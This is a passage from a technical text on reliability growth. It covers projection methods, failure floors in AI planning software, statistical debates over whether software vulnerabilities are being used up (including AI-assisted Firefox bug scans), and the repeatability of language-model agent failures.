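| 1.0 | 0.0076 | 0.0040 |

The people who supply these effectiveness values may want a good result. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of US military practice, a projection can be used to justify a system whose tested reliability falls short of the required level. The panel warned that such projections deserve only limited trust when they rely on subjective effectiveness values. It also opposed using growth models to forecast reliability without thorough validation, and doubted that they would be accurate beyond the very near future.

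An estimate can be too optimistic even when no one exaggerates. Before Crow's method, analysts reduced the count for each failure type by the effectiveness of its fix and divided the total by the hours. In the example this gives 0.007 per hour, which is the limit, not the rate after the fixes. The analysts were therefore counting failure types the team had never seen as already fixed.

A comparison of failures before and after the fixes has a similar bias. The six B types caused 10 failures in the test, but their true combined rate is probably lower, because some of the types appeared only by luck. The estimated rate for all B types is 0.010 failures per hour, of which 0.0036 comes from unseen types, leaving about 0.0064 for the six seen types. At that rate, the six would cause about 6.4 failures in the next 1,000 hours even if the fixes did nothing. A team that compared 6.4 with 10 would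 wrongly conclude that the fixes had reduced these failures by 36%.

More testing shows only slowly how effective the fixes were. Fixes with an effectiveness of 0.7 should leave about two failures from the six types in the next 1,000 hours, and fixes at 0.4 should leave about four. But even with the weaker fixes, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing two failures or fewer. ReliaSoft's *Effectiveness factors for multi phase data* describes a version of the model that estimates effectiveness from the data if the user records when each fix was made. This is better than a guess, but it needs enough later failures to estimate from.

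A fix may also create a new failure type. Crow's method assumes this never happens, and ReliaSoft notes that the effectiveness value does not account for it. A team could accurately measure how much rarer each of its six fixes made the old failures and still overestimate how much the system improved.

Failure types not yet seen in testing can matter more than how effective the fixes are. Snyder and colleagues analyze a missile that failed in 11 of 27 test firings, with seven failure types. Engineers judged the fixes to be between 70% and 95% effective. The method, which comes from Hall's dissertation, requires the analyst to supply the missile's total number of failure types, including those not yet seen. It moves some of the observed failure probability from the seen types to the unseen ones, so a type that caused four failures in 27 firings gets a probability of 8% instead of 15%.

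| Assumed total number of types | Projected chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 | 93% |
| 15 | 84% |
| 50 | 82% |
| No limit | 82% |

If the seven failure types found in testing are the only ones, the repaired missile should fail about once in 15 firings. If there are many more, it should fail more than once in six. With 50 types, even perfect fixes for all seven would raise the chance of success only from 82% to 85%. The estimate is almost the same for 50 types as for infinitely many, so the dangerous assumption is that testing has already found them all.

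### A floor for early AI programs

Crow's A types are failures that managers have decided not to fix. Bastani and Chen (1990) argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* that AI programs also have failures that debugging cannot fix. Many AI programs of the time searched a very large number of possible plans or moves using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search but can miss the best answer. A program could therefore follow its design exactly and still produce a bad plan. Bastani and Chen modified the Musa-Okumoto model to include failures caused by the technique itself. *A Software Reliability Model for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a related article, applies the modified model to a robot that plans its path.

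Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, extended the idea to programs that must plan and act before a deadline. They measured exposure in missions, each of which is one planning problem. While programmers are still removing bugs, the probability of failure on mission *i* is approximately

λ₀/(1 + λ₀θ*i*) + λ₂ + λ₃

The falling term represents failures caused by bugs and is the Musa-Okumoto curve with different parameter names. It starts at λ₀, and a larger θ makes it fall faster. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ are the probabilities of a heuristic failure and a missed deadline. Chen and colleagues kept them separate because a faster computer reduces missed deadlines but not heuristic failures.

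Suppose λ₀ is 0.1, θ is 0.5, heuristic failures have a probability of 0.01 and the program never misses a deadline. Initially, the program fails on 11% of missions, nearly always because of a bug. After 1,000 missions of debugging, the bug term is 0.1/51, or about 0.002, and the total failure probability is 0.012, about five-sixths of it from heuristic failures. Another 9,000 missions of debugging would reduce the total only to 0.0102, so the team should be working on the search method instead by the 1,000th mission.

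To estimate the three terms, testers sort the failures by cause. They fit the falling curve to the failures caused by bugs. For each of the other two causes, they divide the number of failures by the mission number of the last one. If heuristic failures occurred on missions 2, 8 and 25, the estimate is 3/25, or about one failure every eight missions. This is reasonable if testing stopped at mission 25, but if testing continued to mission 100 without another heuristic failure, 3/100 would be a better estimate.

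The sorting is hard because a plan can be poor without being wrong. Chen and colleagues had experts grade each heuristic failure between 0, for a harmless one, and 1, for a definite failure. The system as a whole fails once the grades add up to more than a limit *L*. After debugging has stopped, with the bug term fixed at λ₁, the chance that the software survives *N* missions is

e^(−(λ₁ + λ₃)*N*) × Σₙ [e^(−λ₂*N*)(λ₂*N*)ⁿ/*n*!] *G*ₙ(*L*)

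The first factor is the probability of no bug failure and no missed deadline. The expression in square brackets is the Poisson probability of exactly *n* heuristic failures, and *G*ₙ(*L*) is the probability that their grades total less than *L*. Because the grades accumulate, the hazard for the whole system rises even when heuristic failures arrive at a constant rate.

### Two ways of finding a route

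Chen and colleagues tried the model on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within two minutes while avoiding three radars. Each mission had a new map with 50 to 100 points. The grade of a heuristic failure was the probability that radar would detect the vehicle on its chosen route, and *L* was 1.

The study compared two search algorithms on 10,000 missions each. A* works out the best complete route before the vehicle moves, which can take too long. RTA*, or real-time A*, chooses one step at a time while the vehicle is moving. It misses fewer deadlines but tends to choose routes with more radar exposure.

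RTA* was more reliable for vehicles that had to complete fewer than about 2,600 missions, and A* was more reliable beyond that. Missed deadlines mattered most at first, and RTA* missed fewer of them, but its exposure to radar added up faster and eventually outweighed that advantage. A computer twice as fast improved both algorithms, but it helped A* more because A* had missed more deadlines. A* then became the more reliable algorithm at about 2,500 missions.

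The explanation makes sense, but the exact crossing point deserves little trust. Chen and colleagues put reliability at about 0.8 around the crossing. For A* to survive 2,600 missions with that probability, outright failures such as missed deadlines could occur no more than about once in 11,600 missions. A test of 10,000 missions would then contain about one such failure, far too few for a good estimate. Chen and colleagues also note that a different rule for combining the grades could move the crossing. Their rule is strange because it counts a vehicle that runs a 10% risk of detection ten times as safe every time, although the vehicle has only a 35% chance of escaping detection throughout.

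Even A*, which finds the best route by its own cost measure, had some heuristic failures. The study counted any route with a risk of detection as a failure, and on some maps every route may have passed near a radar. No planning program could remove such failures, because they come from the task and the definition of failure.

### Why the curve alone cannot show a floor

Many rare defects, all of them removable, can together make a failure rate level off, so a plateau does not show that further fixes cannot lower the rate.

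Suppose a program has *N* defects, each causing failures at a rate of *c*/*N*. Under the Jelinski-Moranda model, its expected failure intensity is *c*e^(−*ct*/*N*). As *N* grows, each defect causes failures less often, and the curve approaches a constant *c*. In Miller's family of models, the constant rate is a limit of this kind, so the curves can come arbitrarily close to it.

In the planning example, the heuristic failures had a constant probability of 0.01 per mission. Suppose instead that they came from 200 ordinary defects, each with a probability of 0.00005, and that the team fixed each defect as it appeared. The bug term is the same in both cases.

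| Missions of debugging | Failure probability with a floor | Failure probability with 200 rare defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0115 |
| 10,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0063 |
| 50,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |

Over the first 1,000 missions, the expected number of failures is 17.9 with a floor and 17.6 without one, a difference no statistical test could detect. After 10,000 missions the expected totals are 112 and 91, and the difference begins to show, but only if the pattern of use has stayed the same. With 2,000 defects, each a tenth as common, the team would have to wait ten times as long to see it.

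For a team that will run only 1,000 missions and fixes one defect at a time, the difference hardly matters. Each fix removes half a percent of the remaining failures, so the rate will stay near 0.01 either way. But the difference matters a great deal if the 200 defects share a cause. For example, the program might mishandle maps with a one-way road in 200 places, and a single change to how it reads maps could remove all the defects.

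### What the causes add

Recording the cause of each failure can distinguish cases that look the same on the curve. Suppose the team runs the program for 1,000 missions and makes no fixes. If two lasting problems each cause a failure on one mission in 200, the team will see about ten failures, and about eight will repeat an earlier cause. If 200 rare defects together produce failures at the same overall rate, the team will also see about ten, but almost every one will have a new cause.

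Crow's exponent *b* summarises the same evidence. ReliaSoft notes that a value near 1 means nearly every failure is a new type, and that a project in this position may be in trouble. The National Research Council panel describes military programmes whose reliability stayed well below the target while testers kept finding new failure types. Those programmes had so many things to fix that fixing them one by one made little difference.

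This evidence depends on how the team labels the causes. Ten bad routes on ten different maps count as ten causes if they are labelled by map, but as one if they are all labelled "limits of the heuristic". Someone who believes in a floor on the failure rate can make one appear by choosing broad labels. Failures assigned to λ₂ or λ₃ will also look permanent, because Chen and colleagues' model holds both terms constant. An analyst can partly check this with a separate trend test on the heuristic failures.

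Experiments on the failed missions are more convincing than labels. The team could rerun each mission with a more thorough search and no deadline. If the program now finds a safe route, the original failure came from the heuristic or from lack of time, and a better search or a faster computer might prevent it. If an exhaustive search finds no safe route, none exists on that map. If a safe route exists but the program still misses it, the most likely explanation is a bug.

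The causes are harder to separate in systems that learn from data. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) groups the influences on AI reliability into the operating environment, the data and the model, and stresses that the three interact. If a self-driving car fails to recognise an object that was missing from its training data, engineers could blame any of the three. They could keep the car away from places where such objects occur, collect more examples or change the model, and each choice would remove different failures.

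### Removable by which fixes

A failure floor therefore depends on both the system and the list of possible fixes. In the 1,000-hour example, the B types caused 10 of the 14 failures and the fixes were 70% effective, so at best they could halve the original failure rate. Suppose three of the four A failures came from a bought-in pump, and managers now agree to buy a better one. If the new pump removes 70% of those failures, the floor falls from 0.007 to 0.0049 failures per hour, although the system's past behaviour has not changed. The handbook allows for such decisions, and warns that moving a failure type from A to B makes an earlier projection less accurate.

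The lasting terms in the AI model can change for the same reason. A faster computer lowers the rate of missed deadlines, and replacing RTA* with A* lowers the rate of heuristic failures. Bastani and Chen listed another source of improvement, the growing store of knowledge that many AI programs consulted. Adding a fact to it might prevent a failure that no correction to the code could prevent.

An estimate of the floor is more useful when reported with its assumptions about fixes. A manager can see what to question in "about 0.007 failures per hour, if we keep the present pump and our fixes remain 70% effective," but not in "the remaining failures are random."

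## Testing whether security vulnerabilities are being used up

A security vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker get past a program's protections. Ordinary users rarely trigger one by accident, so most are found by people looking for them. Researchers and software companies have spent decades finding and patching vulnerabilities, assuming that each patch leaves fewer for attackers. If that is right, and people keep searching equally hard, they should find new ones less often. But there could also be so many vulnerabilities that patching barely reduces the number. Analysts have argued about this since 2004, using the trend tests and growth models described earlier.

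### Rescorla's four operating systems

The dispute began when Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all this patching had any measurable effect. The answer matters because publishing a vulnerability also tells attackers about it, and many users install patches late. Rescorla reasoned that publication reduces the harm from break-ins only if

*p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂) > *C*₂

where *C*₂ is the harm attackers do after publication, *C*₁ is the extra harm they do while only they know of the vulnerability, and *p* is the chance that they would have found it unaided. If the stock is practically inexhaustible, *p* is close to zero for any one vulnerability and publication does more harm than good.

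Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST. ICAT did not record when programmers introduced each vulnerability, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. This makes some vulnerabilities look newer than they are, because people who report them often check only recent versions. The error exaggerates how fast vulnerabilities are running out, so it cannot explain a failure to find a decline. Rescorla kept only widely affected programs and dropped entries without usable dates, which left 1,391 vulnerabilities.

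The first analysis took four operating systems and counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter after release. A straight line fitted to the counts gave these results:

| System | Released | Vulnerabilities | Change in the count per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 59% |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 17% |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 17% |
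| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 17% |

The Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes an exponential decline, did no better, and it could not be fitted at all to the Windows NT data. The Laplace test showed a significant decline only at the very end of each record, where Rescorla considered the data too incomplete to trust. Rescorla therefore could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

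Some of these four results are stronger evidence than others. The line for Red Hat falls steeply, from about 8 vulnerabilities a quarter to 1.5 in under three years, but the record is too short and irregular to show whether the improvement is real. Windows NT and Solaris are more informative, with about seven years of data each. If discoveries had halved from the first half of those records to the second, the slope would have been about −0.2 a quarter, which is at or beyond the edge of the 95% range for both systems.

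Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code. Of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. The p-value for 2000 fell from 5.7% to 4.5% when Rescorla filled in about 100 missing version numbers. Rescorla took this kind of sensitivity as a sign that the apparent trends were artifacts of the analysis.

Pooling all the vulnerabilities by age did produce a decline, and the fitted exponential curve had a half-life of 2.8 years. But the data covered only a few years, and a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old vulnerability. Old vulnerabilities would therefore have been scarce in the pool even if searchers were finding them at a constant rate.

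### The replies from OpenBSD

Ozment answered in 2005, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, with better data on one system, OpenBSD. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers prioritize security, and anyone can inspect every change they have made to its code. Ozment could therefore trace each vulnerability to the day someone wrote the faulty lines. In the 30 months after version 2.2 was released, 39 of its vulnerabilities came to light.

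Ozment tried ten growth models on the monthly counts, and two fitted acceptably. Their estimates of the vulnerabilities remaining were 10.6 and 4.1, the second with a 95% range of 0 to 18. This was thin support for depletion, since the first model passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 5.1%, while three others failed it with 4.5%. Ozment acknowledged that models without depletion might fit too, and credited Rescorla with pointing this out.

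Ozment argued separately that *p* is not near zero, using Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities in those bulletins, and in 14 cases (7.7%) at least two people had found the same one independently. The true share is probably higher, because a second finder could get credit only while Microsoft was still preparing the patch. This is good evidence that attackers can rediscover what researchers find. It is weaker evidence about how many vulnerabilities exist, since several people could find the same few easy ones while thousands of hard ones remain undiscovered.

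A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* replaced the trend analysis with a much larger one, covering 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. Of these, 87 were already in the code when version 2.3 came out in May 1998. Ozment and Schechter called them foundational and tested them separately, so that vulnerabilities in newer code could not hide a decline in the older ones. They also merged closely related vulnerabilities reported within a few days of each other, because counting duplicates separately would make the results look more precise than they were.

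People reported 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. If the reporting rate had been constant, a drop at least this large would occur about once in 1,000 times. The Laplace test gave some evidence of a decline by the end of the fourth year, but the result was not significant until the end of the sixth. A three-year study of OpenBSD would have missed the decline, just as Rescorla may have missed one in FreeBSD or Red Hat. In a note added to the 2005 paper, Ozment tells readers to use the later analysis, in which the decline starts later and is slower.

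Of seven growth models, only Musa-Okumoto passed the checks on both fit and prediction. Its estimated rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 foundational vulnerabilities a day. Ozment and Schechter also used it to estimate that searchers had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. That estimate is doubtful because the model has no finite total of vulnerabilities. A curve with those starting and ending rates predicts roughly 50 more discoveries in the next seven and a half years, and more after that.

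The decline in discoveries is much better supported than the estimate of how many vulnerabilities remained. It was also slow, as searchers took 2.6 years to find the first half of the foundational vulnerabilities reported in the study. The study couldn't establish why discoveries slowed, because nobody knew how many people were searching, for how long or how skilfully. Searchers may have moved on to newer code. Version 2.4 introduced two security components, and its new code had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the foundational code. Ozment and Schechter suspected that the security components had drawn extra attention.

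### Fitting the running total

In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya disputed Rescorla's curve fitting. Rescorla had fitted the number of vulnerabilities found in each period, while Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the running total, using data from three operating systems. Rescorla's two curves then passed a goodness-of-fit test on Red Hat Linux 6.2 and Windows XP, but not on Windows 95.

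But passing this test is weak evidence that a curve is correct, because the test assumes independent observations and each month's running total includes all the earlier discoveries. Almost any smooth rising curve will stay close to a running total, and the p-values were suspiciously high, in one case 99.9999%. The successful fits also showed hardly any depletion. For Red Hat, the exponential curve implied a total of about 5,630 vulnerabilities, of which searchers had found 118. The discovery rate under that curve is practically constant, so the refit does not support Rescorla's critics.

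Alhazmi and Malaiya preferred an S-shaped curve of their own, which passed on all three systems. If Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, their model is

dΩ/d*t* = *A*Ω(*B* − Ω)

where *A* sets the pace and *B* is the number that people will eventually find. The factor *B* − Ω shrinks as the stock runs down. The factor Ω represents growing attention as more people install the system. For Red Hat this model put the total at 125, not 5,630, and by their measure it fitted better. Still, both curves had passed the same test on the same data.

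The model's most useful feature is that it accounts for how much attention a program gets. Discoveries in Windows 95 levelled off at about 50, but by then few people still used it and there was little reward for attacking it. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute such levelling-off to both falling attention and a smaller number of vulnerabilities left to find. *B* therefore estimates how many vulnerabilities people will find, which may be far fewer than the program contains.

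### What a count of discoveries depends on

The expected number of discoveries in a month is roughly

*E* × Σ*q*ᵢ

where *E* is the effort spent searching, *q*ᵢ is the chance of finding vulnerability *i* with one unit of effort, and the sum covers every vulnerability that nobody has found yet. Patching shortens the list, new code lengthens it, and a better searcher raises the *q*ᵢ. A count of discoveries combines all of these.

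The number of vulnerabilities found can change greatly with search effort alone. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relied on. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, OpenSSL's monthly code changes had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The count had been low before Heartbleed because few people were looking for vulnerabilities.

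Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find more vulnerabilities, or that more vulnerabilities require more people to fix them. Either way, an analyst who sees fixes decline needs to know whether the team shrank.

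New code makes a vulnerability count for the whole product harder to interpret. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both products, the number of known vulnerabilities per line generally fell from release to release, both overall and in inherited code. In newly written code, it fluctuated without a clear trend. A product can therefore keep gaining new vulnerabilities while those in its older code are being used up.

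Even the decline in inherited code is uncertain, because the study could count only vulnerabilities found by 2020. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, there had been less time to find those in recent releases. If many more vulnerabilities were later found in old code, the figures would rise for every release that had contained it.

Vulnerability lists record the first discovery of each vulnerability, so they cannot show whether patches work. They are still the right data for the dispute over whether vulnerabilities are being used up, which is about how many remain undiscovered. But even if fewer new vulnerabilities are found, users who never installed the patches for old ones are still exposed to them.

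### The jump in Firefox

In February 2026, Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found in a scan. In April, it fixed 271 in Firefox 150, found with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's announcement of these results, *The zero-days are numbered*, said that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can exploit before a patch exists.

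The first part is true but doesn't settle much, because any program of limited length has a limited number of defects, even one with 30,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities. The important claim is that searchers can now find nearly all the vulnerabilities. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, made this claim more explicitly. Holley said that automated techniques could now cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs".

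Mozilla's first reason was that its engineers had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and the model could not. But the model could find examples of every kind and still miss most of the individual vulnerabilities. The second reason was that the model had found no vulnerability that an elite human researcher could not have found, which the engineers took as a sign that no stranger kinds remained to be found. This comparison covers only vulnerabilities the model did find, so it would miss any that neither people nor the model can find.

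The increase from 22 to 271 doesn't mean that Firefox got worse. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, describes bugs that had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. The two figures also come from different models, tools and amounts of searching. After the first scan, Mozilla built its own system for running many searches in parallel, testing each suspected bug and removing duplicates.

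Finding many vulnerabilities is equally poor evidence that few remain. Suppose a new searcher finds 300 in its first month. The table shows what would happen next for three different starting totals if developers fixed each vulnerability promptly and added no new ones, and the search stayed the same.

| Stock at the start | Share of the stock found each month | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
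|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 210 | 147 | 103 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 270 | 243 | 219 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 300 | 297 | 294 | 291 |

The three cases differ only after the first month. Even a steep fall would be ambiguous if some vulnerabilities were much harder to find than others, because the searcher might have used up the ones it was good at finding and left many that a different searcher could find.

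Mozilla was more cautious in May than in April. It wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs, and that it had concentrated its scans on selected files and functions. A search of selected files can't show how many vulnerabilities are left in the others.

### The counts since April

Later figures come from several sources and measure different things. Mozilla gives monthly totals of security fixes up to April. Mozilla's advisories for Firefox 153 (2026) and Firefox 155 (2026) list entries with public identifiers. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports the fixes in an October release. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports vulnerabilities found by a different company's model.

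| Period or release | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Each month of 2025 | 20–30 | All security fixes |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | All security fixes |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security fixes |
| Firefox 153, July | 60, plus 3 group entries | Published entries |
| Firefox 155, September | 25, plus 4 group entries | Published entries |
| Firefox 159, October | 167 | Security fixes in the release |
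| Reported in November | 81 | Finds by GPT-6 Cyber |

A group entry in this table can hold any number of bugs that Mozilla found internally. The three in Firefox 150 held 316 between them, but the advisories for versions 153 and 155 don't give the sizes of their groups, so the table doesn't establish a fall from 423 to 25. The fall from 60 to 25 therefore mostly concerns bugs credited to individual finders, over just two releases, with no record of how hard those people were searching.

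The October and November figures are also hard to combine. TecStudio's headline credits OpenAI's tools with all 167 fixes, but OpenAI counts only 81 vulnerabilities found by GPT-6 Cyber. TecStudio may have attributed the whole release to one source. The published count also doesn't separate vulnerabilities that were already in the code in April from those developers introduced later. Any that were there in April were either missed by Mythos Preview or in files nobody had pointed it at, while newer ones don't show how many old vulnerabilities remain.

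Other browsers have seen similar surges. Google's Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026). The same report says security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Figures for effort are rare, but this one covers repairing vulnerabilities, and the analysis requires data on the effort spent finding them.

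### A series that could test the claim

Mozilla could test whether Firefox's older vulnerabilities are being used up by tracking only the code that was already in Firefox 150, as Ozment and Schechter did with OpenBSD. For each newly found vulnerability, engineers would trace the faulty lines to the release that introduced them, and they would count vulnerabilities from later releases separately. Separating the counts matters more as AI writes more code, and Mozilla warns that AI-assisted development could make bugs more complex at least as fast as searchers get better at finding them.

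The searcher would also have to stay the same. Engineers could use one version of the model with fixed instructions and give it the same number of attempts on every file each month. They would record when each vulnerability was found as well as when it was fixed, since one release can contain fixes from several weeks of searching. If the number of new vulnerabilities found in the old code each month then fell from 300 to 210 to 147, this searcher would be running out of vulnerabilities it could find.

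Estimating how many vulnerabilities a model missed requires a different searcher. One method is to give two models the same unpatched copy of the code and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 271 vulnerabilities and the second finds 100. If 80 of the 100 are also on the first list, the first model found 80% of what the second did, which suggests a total of about 340. If only 10 are on both lists, the estimate is about 2,700. The calculation is the same as for planted defects, with the second model's finds replacing the planted ones.

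The 81 vulnerabilities GPT-6 Cyber found can't be used for this comparison, because Mozilla had already patched the earlier discoveries and OpenAI counted only previously undisclosed ones. The two models would also have to search independently. Models trained in similar ways may find the same easy vulnerabilities and miss the same hard ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated number of vulnerabilities too low. A large overlap might therefore only mean that the models search alike, but a small one would be good evidence that many vulnerabilities remain.

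## Testing whether an AI system's failures are repeatable

A vulnerability in Firefox stays in the code until someone changes it, so the same attack will usually work again. A language model's mistakes are less stable. It may answer a question wrongly and then correctly a minute later, although nobody has changed anything. An analyst who runs each question once cannot tell a system that always fails on certain inputs from one that occasionally fails on all of them.

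### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software then picks a token at random with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). The setting *T*, called the temperature, controls how often the software picks a lower-scoring token. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

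Turning off sampling by setting the temperature to zero does not make a model more accurate in general. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and is wrong 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, it will always be right. If it had been wrong 70% of the time instead, it would always be wrong at zero, so an intermittent failure would become a repeatable one.

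Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several reasons why the arithmetic differs between runs, including how many other users' requests the server is handling and how the chip schedules its work. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be completely different. A provider could prevent this by always doing the additions in the same order, but that usually makes the system slower.

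AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also depend on things outside the model. A website may change between runs, or a search may time out. A team can rule out these differences by saving the tool responses from one run and replaying them in the next, but this works only while the agent keeps making the same requests.

### Splitting the variance

The basic procedure is to run each input several times and estimate its failure probability *p* as the share of runs that failed. The inputs should reflect how often each kind occurs in real use. If a failed run scores 1 and a successful one 0, and *q* is the average of *p* over all inputs, the total variance of the scores splits into two parts:

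*q*(1 − *q*) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

The variance in a system's pass-or-fail results has two parts, the variation in success rate between tasks and the variation between runs of the same task. Three systems that each succeed 90% of the time have the same total variance, 0.09, but the split between the two parts can differ greatly. The first system always fails the same tenth of its tasks. The second has a one in ten chance of failing any task. The third always fails 5% of its tasks and fails each of the others about one time in 19.

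| System | Var(*p*) | E[*p*(1 − *p*)] | A failed run fails again | Success on all eight of eight runs | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tenth always fails | 0.09 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Any task fails one time in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 10% | 43% | Over 99.99% |
| Some of each | 0.043 | 0.047 | 53% | 62% | 95% |

AI researchers often write success on all *k* runs as pass^*k*, and success on at least one of them as pass@*k*. The gap between these measures is zero for the first system and very large for the second.

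Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails on the same tasks every time to one whose failures vary between runs, because engineers can investigate a fixed set of failing tasks or keep the system away from them. They are right if somebody knows which tasks those are. The system with varying failures is better for a user who can recognise a bad answer and ask again.

### How many runs are enough

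Two runs per task can be enough to estimate the split for a whole system. With 1,000 tasks, each of the three systems would fail about 100 on the first run. If the team reruns only those failed tasks, about 100, 10 or 53 will fail again, depending on the system, so the three are easy to tell apart.

Estimating *p* for a single task and testing a repair to an intermittent bug both take far more runs. After five successes in five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is still about 45%.

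Running each task only a few times also makes tasks look more different than they are. If a team runs the second system five times on each task, its estimates of *p* will have a variance of 0.09/5, or 0.018, by chance alone, even though every task has the same *p*. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the average of the estimated *p*(1 − *p*) by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs per task, and subtracts the result from the total variance to estimate Var(*p*).

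A beta-binomial model pools the evidence from all the tasks. It assumes that each task's *p* comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, much as Littlewood's growth model draws defect rates from a gamma distribution. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *x* failures in *K* runs, the estimate for a task is

(*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *b* + *K*)

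With *a* = 1/9 and *b* = 1, the average failure probability is 10%. A task that fails in none of five runs then has an estimated failure probability of 1.8% instead of 0%, and a task that fails in all five has one of 84% instead of 100%.

The model also gives the probability that a system succeeds on all *k* runs of a task, which is the product of (*b* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. This probability depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The beta distribution above has the same mean and variance as the third system in the table, but it predicts success on all eight runs for 75% of tasks instead of 62%. For 100 runs, the figures are 57% and 0.4%. A team that needs to know how often a system succeeds on all eight runs should run each task eight times, because an estimate from five runs depends partly on the model. The team can also check the model's fit against the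 share of tasks that fail every run. Over five runs, that share would be 5% for the third system, but the beta distribution predicts 2.2%.

### What recent measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do not offer that setting, so those models' results include variation from random sampling.

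The study measures outcome consistency as the average across tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them fail. Consistency was low to modest for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Overall reliability, which combined consistency with other measures, improved only slightly over the two years while accuracy rose. *New Paper*, an earlier summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but the researchers later acknowledged that readers had found a mistake in the calculation as first stated, so that range may be unreliable.

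With only five runs, the score makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent completes half the time gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0. The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must score at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed, and an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for it. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that large models have more ways to attempt a task.

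Some repeatable failures come from errors in the test. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline set. An agent can fail such a task every time while doing exactly what the customer asked. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, accuracy rose significantly but consistency did not reliably improve. This is what one would expect if agents had failed many of the removed tasks every time.

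The study also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning made some agents fail more often. A failure that recurs on every run of one wording may therefore disappear with another. To measure the effect of wording, a team can run several wordings of each task repeatedly and divide the variance in results between tasks, wordings and runs.

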